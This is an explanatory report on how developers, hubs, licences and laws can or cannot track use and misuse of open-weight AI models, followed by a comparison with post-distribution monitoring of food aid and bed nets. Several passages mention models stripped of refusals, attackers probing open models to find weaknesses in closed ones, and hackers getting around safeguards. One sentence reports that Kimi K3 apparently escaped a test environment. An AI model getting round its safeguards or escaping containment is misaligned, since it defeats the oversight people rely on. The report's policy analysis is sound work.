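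N(open) / N(closed) = R(open) / R(closed) × [d(closed) × p(closed)] / [d(open) × p(open)]

Suppose there were 20 published cases of misuse for closed models and 10 for open-weight ones. If both types of misuse were equally likely to become public, these counts would suggest that people misuse closed models twice as often as open-weight ones. If misuse of a closed model were ten times as likely to become public, the same counts would suggest that people misuse open-weight models five times as often as closed ones. The published cases don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, so the counts alone can't show which type of model is safer.

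Misuse of closed models is probably easier to detect, but developers don't necessarily find or publish all of it. NDTV reports that researchers found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots from a Chinese company that sells hacking software, and so learned that the company had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Unit 42's report made OpenAI's ban in the DeepSeek case public. A developer may also keep quiet about a ban to avoid bad publicity, or announce it to show that its safeguards work.

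Some misuse of open-weight models is easier to detect than the rest. LAMEHUG used a model on Hugging Face's service, and the hacker Unit 42 investigated used DeepSeek's own API. Of the cases described here, only CopyCop clearly involved a model that the offenders ran themselves, and it published its articles publicly. Someone who writes fraudulent letters with a model on a laptop leaves no request logs or public website. The known cases also overrepresent careless people, such as those who expose their files or send their plans to a decoy.

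The same person may also use both types of model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to study directly because their developers monitor and control access. The preparation would then be private, and only the final attempt would appear in the records of the closed model's developer, so a researcher would count the case as misuse of a closed model.

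Offenders' preferences don't settle the question either, because they have reasons to choose both kinds of model. Monitoring and bans make open-weight models more appealing, and Unit 42 believes that such controls probably pushed its hacker towards DeepSeek. But the strongest closed models also attract offenders. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, told reporters that Chinese hackers very much want Western models, even though their safeguards take more effort to get around.

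Counting the models that no longer refuse requests doesn't show how people use them. CBS News found more than 8,000 such models listed on Hugging Face, while Recorded Future connected only two with CopyCop.

Developers of closed models can at least estimate how much misuse they fail to detect. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. A developer could similarly compare the accounts it has banned with those that outside investigators find. If investigators found 20 criminal accounts and the developer had already banned 12 of them, it would be catching roughly 60%. If it had banned 300 such accounts in total, there would be about 500. This assumes that the two searches are independent, but careless criminals are easier for both to catch, so the true total would probably be higher.

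No developer has a list of bans for models that people run themselves. Two security firms could compare the cases they have found, but both rely largely on exposed servers, captured malware and public websites, so their lists could overlap almost completely and still omit everyone who runs a model offline.

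## Do licences, access conditions or laws give anyone a right to know?

A person who runs a model offline leaves no logs for others to find, but the licence they accepted, the developer's conditions for downloading the model, or the law could still require them to report what they do with it. In late 2026, the main licences and laws require almost no such reporting from users. The strictest duties fall on developers, who may have to report serious incidents but often have no way of learning about them.

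### What users promise when they accept a licence

A licence sets the terms on which a developer lets other people copy and use a model. Many developers choose permissive licences that were written for ordinary software and allow almost any use. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which is permissive. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. Meta and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, wrote additional terms.

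| Licence | What the user has to do | When the user has to contact the developer |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (GLM-5.2) | Keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copies | Never |
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | The same, and mark any files they changed before passing them on | Never |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Obey a list of banned uses, display "Built with Llama" on products, and begin the names of published derivatives with "Llama" | Only if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model |
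| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | The same as MIT, and display "Kimi K2" in any commercial product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Never |

None of these licences requires users to report what they do with the model. Meta ends its list of banned uses by asking people to report violations, but does not require them to. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run gpt-oss on classified computers with no outside connection and no relationship with OpenAI.

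A duty to report would also conflict with a long tradition in software. Under the Free Software Foundation's definition, users of free software must be able to change a program and use their version privately without mentioning that it exists. A developer that demanded usage reports would have trouble calling its model open source.

The display rules are more useful for monitoring because they require notices that the public can see. If a bank's chatbot displays the words "Built with Llama", Meta can learn about it without asking the bank. Moonshot's rule applies only to very large products, so the Nairobi firm could build its farming app on Kimi K2 and never mention the model. People who use a model for fraud are unlikely to display its name even if the licence requires it.

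To enforce a licence, a developer has to discover that someone has broken it, identify that person and find a court with power over them. The propaganda network CopyCop probably used altered versions of Llama, and Meta's terms ban disinformation, but a lawsuit against an anonymous network with servers in Russia would have achieved little. No well-known court judgment has tested the use restrictions in Meta's licence or the display rule in Moonshot's. Licence terms are more likely to influence large companies, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect, than the users a developer would most like to stop.

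### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's abilities because they are stored in the weights, but the licence is a separate document that whoever fine-tunes the model has to copy or mention again.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often people do so. They collected the records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified about 1.03 million links between parent models and their derivatives. They found 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, such as surveillance or writing malware. These models had 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away.

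A program searched each licence for prohibitions and named harms. The team checked its results against 200 licences that a person and a language model had also classified. In that sample, 96% of the licences the program flagged did contain such restrictions, and the program found 91% of the licences that contained them.

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. As a formula, the share left after n steps is about:

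S(n) = 2^(−n/1.31)

This gives a 59% chance that the public licence still shows a restriction after one step, 35% after two, 20% after three and under 3% after seven. If a developer bans surveillance, one person fine-tunes the model, a second merges the result with another model and a third compresses it, the final version's public licence has only about a one in five chance of still showing a restriction.

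The researchers also measured how often the public records were good enough to determine a derivative's status. They counted a model as undecidable if its own licence was missing or unrecognisable, if an ancestor's records had such a gap, or if it came from a merge of models whose conflicting terms nobody had resolved. The records were good enough for 38% of models after one step. The share rose above half at some points between two and four steps, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. Xu and colleagues call the point where it drops below 20%, here seven steps, the "governance horizon".

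Most derivatives are much fewer than seven steps from the original, so the 38% figure matters more in practice. It means the records were inadequate for 62% of models only one step away. But the test is strict, because it counts a derivative with no stated licence as undecidable even if its page names the parent and the parent's terms are clear. A lawyer could read the parent's licence in that case. Xu and colleagues also stress that a legal obligation doesn't end just because its public record has disappeared.

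Merging makes the problem slightly worse. Among merged models, 4.5% carried a permissive licence when all the parents with known terms had use restrictions, compared with 6.6% when only some of the parents did. The researchers couldn't rule out that the age of the models explained part of this small difference.

For comparison, they examined Python software packages that depend on packages with a strict copyleft licence, which requires people to share derived software on the same terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strictness of the licences fell from 1 to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 up to the fifth. Software packages list the other packages they need in a machine-readable form, so the chain can be traced. The comparison is loose because it measures the strictness of licences in general rather than their restrictions on harmful uses, but it suggests that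 better record-keeping would help.

Xu and colleagues simulated several rules that a hub could impose. If the hub filled in missing licences by copying the terms of known ancestors, the horizon didn't move until the hub had corrected more than half of the missing entries. Many chains of models have no ancestor with clear terms, so there is nothing to copy. A rule that every model must declare a licence worked better:

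| Share of missing licences corrected | Horizon when every model must declare a licence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7.3 steps on average |
| 50% | 8.5 steps on average |
| 75% | 19.8 steps on average |

Part of this improvement comes from the simulation's design. When a model had no ancestor with clear terms, the simulated rule classified it as restricted by default. This makes the record complete but doesn't show what the model's maker intended. Even from a complete record, people could learn only which uses are forbidden, and a developer would need other evidence to find out whether anyone obeys.

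### What a developer can ask before the download

A developer can also collect information before it hands over the weights. On Hugging Face, it can require people to log in, share their username and email address, and answer questions such as where they work and how they plan to use the model. It can approve everyone automatically or review each request by hand.

The resulting list lets the developer contact people if the model turns out to have a serious fault, which a download count doesn't. The list is less useful for learning how people use the model, because they write their answers before they have tried it and the hub doesn't check whether the answers are true.

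Forms also don't record people who get the model from someone else. If one registered user publishes a compressed version without a form, everyone who downloads that version is missing from the list. This gap is large because repackaged versions account for so many of the hub's downloads.

A stricter approach is to verify users' identities. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are today. An article on the legal website Just Security objects that forcing developers to identify their users would destroy the core of open access. Both points are reasonable. Hospitals and universities could probably pass such checks, but a student or a small firm might give up, and the model would then no longer be open in the usual sense.

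Verification is difficult even for the developer of a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic processed every request to these models but couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

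### What staged release reveals

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to security partners, then through an API, and then as published weights. A developer can learn a lot during a staged release like this. It knows who its security partners are and can require them to report what they find as a condition of access. It can still change the model in response, or decide not to publish it.

Z.AI lost control of the model once the weights were public, but it still has some sources of information. Security partners can report new faults, and Z.AI can monitor its own API, though customers can now switch to another host or run the model themselves.

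Staged release therefore reveals a lot about what a model can do but little about how people will use it later. Security testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities, so their requests aren't a sample of ordinary use. Requests made during the API stage are a better sample, but they leave out people who wait for the weights.

Tse and colleagues propose a voluntary framework in which developers decide how to release a model based on its risk. A developer would publish the weights of a low-risk model in full. For a medium-risk model, it might release in stages, limit downloads to approved users or offer only an API while it evaluates whether to publish. It would suspend the release of a model with unacceptable risks. If a developer discovers such risks only after publication, the framework relies on measures by hubs, hosts and others.

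DeepSeek has adopted a similar policy. According to Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом*, the company will assign models to one of three risk levels in four areas, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, and won't publish the weights if it considers the danger too high. Such decisions depend on predictions about misuse, and better evidence of how people used earlier models would improve those predictions.

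### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding rules on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The basic rules require a developer to document how it built and tested a model, and to give technical information to companies that build products on it. They don't require anyone to report who uses the model.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from these documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", as the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for this exemption if its licence restricts use by companies with many users. Llama therefore appears not to qualify because of Meta's 700-million-user rule, while a model under the MIT licence can.

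Developers of models with systemic risk have stricter duties, whether or not the weights are public. They must assess and reduce serious risks, keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites figures from the research organisation Epoch AI that put the Chinese models with the most training computing at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the largest open-weight models can exceed this limit. The Act gave the Commission power to impose fines for violations from August 2026.

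The EU's Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with these rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the chapter on safety and security covers risks throughout a model's life, as well as ongoing monitoring. A developer that signs the code agrees to make its first report on an incident within two days if the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

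These periods begin when the developer learns of its model's involvement. If criminals used a private copy of a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer might never learn that the model was its own, so the two-day period would never begin. The code suggests ways to reduce this problem, such as reading news and police reports and making it easy for users and other companies to report incidents. In the LAMEHUG case, for example, the developer could have learned of its model's involvement from the report by Ukraine's computer emergency team.

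*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are difficult to monitor after release and puts more emphasis on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand. An earlier paper, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), found significant gaps in how the Act and a draft of the code dealt with such models. The final rules still give a developer no power to demand information from someone who has downloaded its weights.

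Someone who changes a model can become a provider with their own legal duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the change.

Few modifiers will reach this threshold. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to retrain the whole model on more than about five trillion to reach it. If the Nairobi firm fine-tuned the model on ten million tokens of farming questions, it would use less than a millionth of the original computing. The threshold spares small firms the rules meant for large developers. But removing a model's safeguards also takes very little computing, so people who do this will almost never count as providers.

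### What Chinese guidance and export rules ask

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is guidance rather than law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explained that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, which gives companies a reason to follow it.

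The framework text published by the Cyberspace Administration of China recognises that people can remove or weaken the safeguards of open-weight models and that developers can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders have trouble auditing them. According to the interview with Wen, the new version calls for better security in the open-source ecosystem and identifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. Such prohibitions don't by themselves require users to report how they use the models.

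The first version of the framework, in 2024, already listed tracing the end use of AI systems among its technical measures, the Hong Kong news agency ET Net reported at the time. In July 2026, a commentary from a media account run by China's state broadcaster was still proposing systems for reporting major incidents and managing derivatives after release.

China's export rules come closer to requiring information about users. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed to require export licences for the core technology of certain large models, including their weights. The proposal covers models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, have at least two trillion weights, or rank among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or how often people call the model. Usage rankings like OpenRouter's could therefore help decide which models need a licence.

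The licensing rules were a draft, open for comment until 15 November. But the ministry also introduced a temporary registration system that took effect immediately. Companies that transfer or license the listed technologies abroad have to register first and state the recipient, the user and the end use on the form.

A company that sells a model to one foreign buyer can answer these questions, but one that plans to publish the weights can only answer that the recipient is anyone with an internet connection. It is also unclear whether publication counts as an export. ChinaTalk points out that the form also asks about exports without a contract, which may refer to open release. The proposed controls exclude technology that is already public, so they can't recover existing copies. According to Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, they also wouldn't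 cover access through APIs and websites.

These rules could give the Chinese government a say in whether a powerful model becomes public. This fits the approach described in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). They expect Beijing to let companies publish basic models freely, require security reviews for the most advanced models, and keep the most sensitive ones in China. A foreign user who downloads a model after its approval would still not have to report anything.

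### What the United States can still control

In 2026, the United States had a voluntary government review of the risks of advanced AI models, but it apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that this makes little sense, because a model can behave dangerously whether or not its weights are public. His example is Kimi K3, which cybersecurity researchers say escaped from a test environment. Including open-weight models would give the government more information before release about what they can do, but it would not show how people use them afterwards.

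Anthropic has proposed compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it has a commercial interest in such rules, though this doesn't make its safety arguments wrong.

US export controls are hard to apply to published weights. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains that these controls developed around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. When a developer publishes weights, there is no particular recipient to check. A January 2025 rule controlled the export of some advanced models' weights but not published weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Commerce Department excluded them because it judged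 that the benefits of allowing their publication outweighed the risks at the time. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

Export controls can still affect the companies people rely on to find or run a model. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on a dangerous model could reach hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He accepts that some people would get around it, but believes most ordinary users and companies would not. His argument is strongest for the largest models and weaker for small ones, like the one CopyCop probably used, because people can share those privately and run them at home.

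A law could instead require these companies to keep their records of downloads and customers for longer, or to report certain customers. Banning US hosts from running a popular Chinese model would lead some of its users to move to foreign hosts or their own machines, where US authorities could learn even less.

Some proposals would instead make companies legally responsible for harm. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes US proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A group of over 230 technology companies and organisations opposed these proposals in a letter against broad restrictions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper with almost the same title as the LessWrong post, suggests that commercial distributors of open-weight models should be liable for foreseeable harm, following the EU's revised rules on defective products. Those rules allow courts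 to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, so someone harmed by a product could obtain records that the company would otherwise keep private. Liability might also encourage hosts to watch their customers more closely, though they could respond by keeping fewer records that could be used against them.

### How investigators could use existing powers

Police and intelligence agencies can sometimes obtain information that developers can't. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows them, with the required authorisation, to intercept communications, get records of who communicated with whom and when, and access computers covertly. Police can also search premises and seize devices under other laws.

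Parliament didn't write these powers with open-weight models in mind. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British security think tank, asks the government to clarify how the powers apply to them before criminals use such models routinely. Hosted use raises fewer practical problems than self-hosted use, because a host may have account details and prompts. It is less clear whether a request to a model legally counts as a communication, as a message to a person does, and whether every model host falls under the rules for telecommunications companies. A host abroad may also refuse to cooperate or take months to reply.

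If a suspect runs the model on a laptop, there may be no communication to intercept. Investigators would have to seize the laptop or gain covert access to it, and would find past prompts only if the software had saved them. They might also find the model and any examples the suspect used to retrain it. Those examples could be good evidence of purpose, but possessing an ordinary open-weight model is not suspicious, since millions of people have downloaded one.

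Investigators generally need a suspect or a specific operation to justify such intrusive powers. They can use these powers to find out what one fraudster asked a model to do, but not to measure how many other people use the same model for fraud. A law that let them search private computers to measure this would expose far more innocent people and organisations, including clinics and companies that chose an open-weight model to keep their data private.

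## What has monitoring of donated food, bed nets, medicines and cash found?

Many aid agencies visit a random sample of recipients to find out what they received, kept, used or sold. Aid workers call this post-distribution monitoring. Agencies can ask to enter any recipient's home, whereas police usually need a suspect before they can search one. Agencies also compare delivery records with what people say they received, and check markets for sacks marked with a donor's name. Estimates of how much aid is diverted range from under a tenth to a half, partly because "diversion" can mean several things.

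| What happened | Example | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft before delivery | A village head sells rice meant for poor families | Families received less than the warehouse issued |
| Resale by a recipient | A mother sells some of her wheat to buy milk | Interviews and home visits |
| Use for another purpose | A fisherman dries his catch on a bed net | Home visits, or a walk along the beach |

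A donor's sack on a market stall may have been stolen or resold, and the sack alone doesn't show which. Much of the argument about food aid is over which of the two happened.

### Missing rice in Indonesia

After Indonesia's economy collapsed in 1997 and 1998, the government let poor households buy 20 kilograms of rice a month at about 60% below the market price. Village heads usually collected the rice from a government warehouse, divided it up and decided who could buy it. As long as the villages handed over the money, the central government hardly checked what happened to the rice. In one village, the warehouse recorded 1.6 tons delivered on time every month, but residents said deliveries had stopped by the beginning of 2001.

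To measure such losses, Olken (2005), in *Corruption and the Costs of Redistribution*, compared warehouse records for 100 villages with a government survey of 120 households in each. The survey asked whether a household had received rice, but not how much. Olken therefore assumed that every household that received any rice got the full 20 kilograms. In simplified form, his estimate of the missing share is:

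M = Σ max(0, D − 20h) / Σ D

Here D is the number of kilograms of rice the warehouse issued to a village in a month, h is the number of households that received rice, and Σ sums over all villages. The "max" sets a village's loss to zero if its households appear to have received more rice than the warehouse issued.

Olken found that 17.8% of the rice was missing, assuming each household received the full 20 kilograms. The true figure was probably higher, because in a separate survey from 1999, only 19% of recipients had received the full amount and 68% had received less than ten kilograms. When he assumed 15 kilograms per household, the missing share rose to 28%.

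The estimate also depends on the size of the area measured. It fell from 17.8% to 8.7% when Olken combined the same villages into districts. For example, two villages might each be due 2,000 kilograms of rice. In one, 150 households share all the rice and get about 13 kilograms each, but the formula credits them with 3,000 kilograms in total. In the other, 50 households get 20 kilograms each and the village head steals the remaining 1,000. The estimated loss is 1,000 of 4,000 kilograms, or 25%, if the villages are measured separately, but zero if they are combined, because the formula then credits them with all 4,000.

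The worst tenth of Olken's village records accounted for 61% of the missing rice, and about two-thirds of the records had no shortfall. If villagers had forgotten the rice they bought, or hidden it from the interviewers, he would have expected small shortfalls in most villages. When he simulated forgetful villagers, the probability of such an uneven pattern was never above 1%. Losses were larger in thinly populated areas, where he thought monitoring might be harder, and in ethnically mixed ones. He calculated that the losses may have been large enough to cancel out the programme's benefits.

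Villagers usually had to ask the village head to find out how much rice their village was due. In a later experiment covering more than 550 Indonesian villages, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) had cards with information about the programme mailed to eligible households in some of them. In villages that got the cards, eligible households received 26% more subsidy, and ineligible households received no less than before. The experiment is better evidence than most on how to reduce losses, because it compared villages with and without the cards.

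### Ethiopia's wheat

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had 15 emergency food grants in Ethiopia between October 2021 and June 2023, worth over $1.4 billion. The grants paid for food distributed by the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) and a group of charities led by Catholic Relief Services. War in the northern region of Tigray kept USAID's staff away from many distribution sites. They relied mainly on regular video meetings with the two organisations, according to the USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025). Officials told the inspectors that they had little trust in the organisations' data but did little to check it.

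USAID resumed regular visits to Tigray in February 2023, after a ceasefire, and its staff found widespread diversion of food aid in March. By early May, they had found 2,000 tonnes of USAID-branded wheat on sale, enough to feed 134,000 people for a month, according to CTV News' *US says it has suspended all food aid to Ethiopia*. They also visited 63 flour mills and found American food aid there, along with food from France, Japan and Ukraine. USAID eventually found diversion in six of Ethiopia's 11 regions.

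The branding helped the investigators recognise the wheat, but not identify who had sold it. The United States named no culprits, according to DW's *US to resume food aid deliveries to Ethiopia*, while aid organisations accused federal and regional authorities and said soldiers had benefited. An internal World Food Programme audit mentions significant sales by refugees as well as possible fraud in every region. So some of the food in the markets may have been stolen, and some may have been sold by people who had received it as intended.

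USAID stopped food aid to Tigray on 3 May and to all of Ethiopia on 7 June. WFP also paused its general food distributions, a decision that could affect more than 20 million people (Marks and Tadesse, Bloomberg, 2023). School meals and special food for young children and pregnant women continued, but people who had stolen nothing also lost their rations, some for more than five months.

#### Why it took so long to notice

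USAID required both organisations to report theft promptly, but never defined "promptly". Between October 2021 and April 2023, Catholic Relief Services reported 23 incidents and WFP reported three, even though WFP handled more money. The difference reflected willingness to report more than the amount of theft. USAID officials were satisfied with Catholic Relief Services' reports but described WFP's as very late or nonexistent. After USAID reminded WFP of its duty to report, WFP sent 15 reports in about two months, some of them on incidents almost a year old.

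Reports also did little good if nobody acted on them. The inspectors found no record that USAID took further action on 25 of the 45 incidents. In one of these, a truck carrying 42 tonnes of wheat went missing. Only three officials managed the 15 grants, and one of them handled ten, plus 30 grants for other kinds of aid.

USAID could have hired an independent company with local staff to check the deliveries. It had such monitors in other dangerous places, but estimated that planning and hiring could take up to 27 months, and nobody seriously pursued the idea for Ethiopia. After the scandal, it had independent monitors under contract within about four months by joining a contract that another part of USAID in Ethiopia already had.

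The inspectors concluded that USAID would probably have discovered the diversion sooner if it had monitored more thoroughly. This seems right for the methods USAID never tried, such as comparing the organisations' data with other sources. It is less certain for Tigray, where fighting kept visitors out and poor internet connections prevented video tours.

#### What changed afterwards

USAID resumed food aid to refugees in Ethiopia in October 2023, after moving some duties away from the Ethiopian government, according to *USAID resumes food aid to refugees in Ethiopia after theft scandal* (Igoe, 2023). In November, it restarted aid to the rest of the country for a one-year trial. It reduced the government's influence over who received food, planned weekly field visits and looked for ways to rely less on handing out food. The World Food Programme (WFP) planned to work more directly with communities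 and to use technology to check recipients' identities, according to its statement *Widespread food diversion impacts WFP food distributions across Ethiopia*.

These measures address different problems. An identity check can stop an official from collecting rations in the names of people who don't exist, but not a genuine recipient from selling the food afterwards. The inspectors studied the period before USAID discovered the diversion, so their 2025 evaluation doesn't show whether the new controls worked. The US government closed USAID as a separate agency later that year.

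### Half or a tenth? The dispute over Somalia

In March 2010, a UN group monitoring the arms embargo on Somalia reported that up to half of the country's food aid was diverted, according to Capital FM's *Half of Somalia food aid diverted*. The group's sources estimated that local partner organisations and World Food Programme (WFP) staff took about 30%, transport companies 10%, and the armed group in control of an area 5% to 10%. WFP objected in *Food Aid and Somalia's Needy* (2010) that the figure came from interviews with undisclosed sources, and said it would welcome an independent investigation.

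WFP had its own, much lower estimate. After a British television report in 2009, its investigators had looked for WFP food in the markets. A private agency counted sacks in one market in Mogadishu, the capital, and estimated that traders there sold 234 tonnes a month. WFP staff also tracked specially marked bags from the nearby Afgoye area to towns near the border, and found about 20 tonnes arriving each day. The investigators compared the total with the 9,000 tonnes that WFP distributed in Mogadishu and Afgoye in an average month:

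(234 + 20 × 30) / 9,000 ≈ 9%

They rounded this to 10% and concluded that recipients had sold part of their rations to buy things like sugar and tea. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India, WFP's external auditor at the time, reviewed this work in its *Report of the External Auditor on WFP Operations in Somalia* (2011) and considered the evidence too weak for either conclusion.

Because of the fighting, the private agency reached only one of the five markets it had planned to visit in Mogadishu. It found WFP food in six of about 100 shops at that market. The counts covered at most six days in any place, and only one day in one of the towns. If those happened to be quiet days, multiplying by 30 would have made the monthly figure far too low. A fuller report on the border towns, which WFP staff finished after the investigators' visit, pointed to a higher share.

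The auditor also doubted that recipients had sold all of the food found in the markets. Many of the bags were full 50-kilogram bags, and some had reached the border too soon after distribution for traders to have bought loose grain from families and repacked it. The investigators replied that several families could combine their rations and sell a whole bag. That is possible, but there was other evidence of theft. A resident of one camp told a private agency that no food had come for five months. WFP's monitors, who couldn't travel there, had confirmed deliveries to the same camp by telephone.

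The auditor thought that more than 10% of the food might be reaching the markets. It didn't examine the UN group's new evidence, so its audit neither supports nor refutes the claim that half the food was diverted. The two estimates also measure different things, since the UN group tried to estimate how much food people took before it reached the hungry, while WFP counted food on sale. Food that a militia stole and ate would appear only in the UN group's estimate, and a ration that a family sold would appear only in WFP's.

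Donors acted without a reliable figure. The United States had already restricted funding for areas under al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group. DARA (2010), an organisation that assessed how well donors responded to crises, reported that these restrictions and a general cut in American aid forced agencies to reduce their work in southern and central Somalia. Aid reached about two-thirds of the people who needed food in the first half of 2009 but only 44% in the second half, though violence and extortion also made deliveries harder.

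WFP temporarily suspended the three transport companies at the centre of the allegations and set up a telephone hotline. The auditor worried that WFP was planning to spend heavily on detecting losses when it could do more to prevent them, for instance by choosing its partners and registering recipients more carefully. It also advised WFP to decide in advance how to respond to each possible finding. In Ethiopia, more than half of the incident reports later led to no recorded action.

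### Do people sell free bed nets?

Bed nets treated with insecticide protect people from the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Unlike donated food, a net lasts for years, so a monitor can visit a home and look for it. Some economists and aid workers used to argue that recipients should pay a small price for nets, because people who got one for free might waste or resell it.

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing*, tested this argument with pregnant women at clinics in western Kenya. They randomly assigned 16 clinics to give nets away or to sell them for 10, 20 or 40 Kenyan shillings (up to $0.60). Each net had an identifying tag. Three to ten weeks later, interviewers visited a random sample of the women unannounced and asked to see the nets. Neither the women nor the clinics' staff had known that anyone would check.

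The interviewers questioned 226 of the 246 women in the sample. Over 90% still had their nets, whether they had paid or not, and women who got free nets were no more likely to resell them. The researchers saw no second-hand market develop. Even if all 20 women they couldn't interview had sold their nets, more than 80% of the whole sample would still have kept theirs.

About 62% of the women said they were using their nets, and the interviewers saw 57% of the nets hanging. Most of the others had innocent reasons for not using theirs yet, such as waiting for the baby to be born or for an older net to wear out, so it would have been wrong to count every unused net as waste. In a separate study, Dupas found that about 90% of people were using their nets a year after getting them.

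The researchers did find diversion, but by clinics rather than recipients. Four of the 11 clinics that charged for nets sold some to people who weren't pregnant patients, despite a monthly bonus of about $75 for following the rules. None of the five clinics that gave nets away did so, but this difference could be due to chance. If every clinic had been equally likely to break the rules, there would have been about an 18% chance that none of the four violators was a clinic that gave nets away.

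Charging also kept nets from people who needed them. About 65% of the women at the free clinics used one of the nets, compared with 15% at clinics that charged 40 shillings. The charge was meant to prevent waste, but it did much more harm than the waste would have done. According to J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing*, this and similar studies helped persuade policymakers to reduce charges for important preventive health products.

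### What repeated surveys of nets show

Cohen and Dupas looked at a small group of women for a few weeks. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that pays for nets, has much larger surveys that follow its nets for years. In Giving What We Can's *A spotlight on Against Malaria Foundation's Post-Distribution Survey (PDM) process* (2025), AMF staff explain that interviewers visit a sample of households and record whether each net is hanging, stored, missing or thrown away because it has torn.

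The Malawi Red Cross Society (2019) reports that its interviewers visited 22,918 households in 11 districts of Malawi in 2019, nine months after a distribution of bed nets, and found 64% of the nets hanging. They also revisited 1,151 households to check the first results. Repeat visits can expose interviewers who make up answers, but they provide no information about households that nobody reached, which were a fifth of the almost 29,000 the survey had aimed for.

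An earlier survey by the Against Malaria Foundation in Malawi's Balaka district, the third at six-month intervals, found 49% of 14,307 nets hanging and another 7% in the house but not hanging. The foundation's later surveys in the Democratic Republic of Congo measured the share of nets that were still usable. This was 43.5% after 18 months in Sud-Kivu province (*18-month Post-Distribution Monitoring (PDM-18) Sud-Kivu, Democratic Republic of Congo*) and 13% after 27 months in Tanganyika province (*27-month Post-Distribution Monitoring (PDM-27) Tanganyika, Democratic Republic of Congo*).

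Nets tear and people throw them away, so a lost net in these figures was not necessarily stolen. The brand that Cohen and Dupas handed out was meant to last three to five years, so nets that wear out in about two are a serious problem. Better nets or earlier replacements could solve it, but guards and identity checks would make no difference. A single survey can't separate wear from resale very well, because a family that sold its net may say it fell apart. Knowing the age of the nets helps, because wear is unlikely to explain why many are missing after a month.

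AMF has a reason to want good survey results, since donors read them. The organisations that carry out the surveys are independent of AMF, but AMF pays them, according to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell's earlier assessment (2019) judged the results generally positive, with some exceptions, and noted some weaknesses in the methods. AMF publishes poor results, such as those from Tanganyika, which makes it less likely that it hides others.

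### Nets on the beach

Stories of people fishing with donated bed nets have been common for years, and some are true. In early 2008, Minakawa, Dida and colleagues searched the beaches of seven Kenyan villages and found 283 bed nets with fish drying on them (*Unforeseen misuses of bed nets in fishing villages along Lake Victoria*, 2008). The owners had also fished with 72 of these. About 85% of the nets had come free or at a reduced price from charities and health facilities.

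The villagers used the nets because fish dried faster on them than on the traditional papyrus sheets, and because the nets were cheaper. Papyrus sheets cost 150 to 200 shillings, while a subsidised net usually cost 50 and a net from a charity was free. Most of the nets were less than two years old, so the researchers doubted that families had first worn them out at home.

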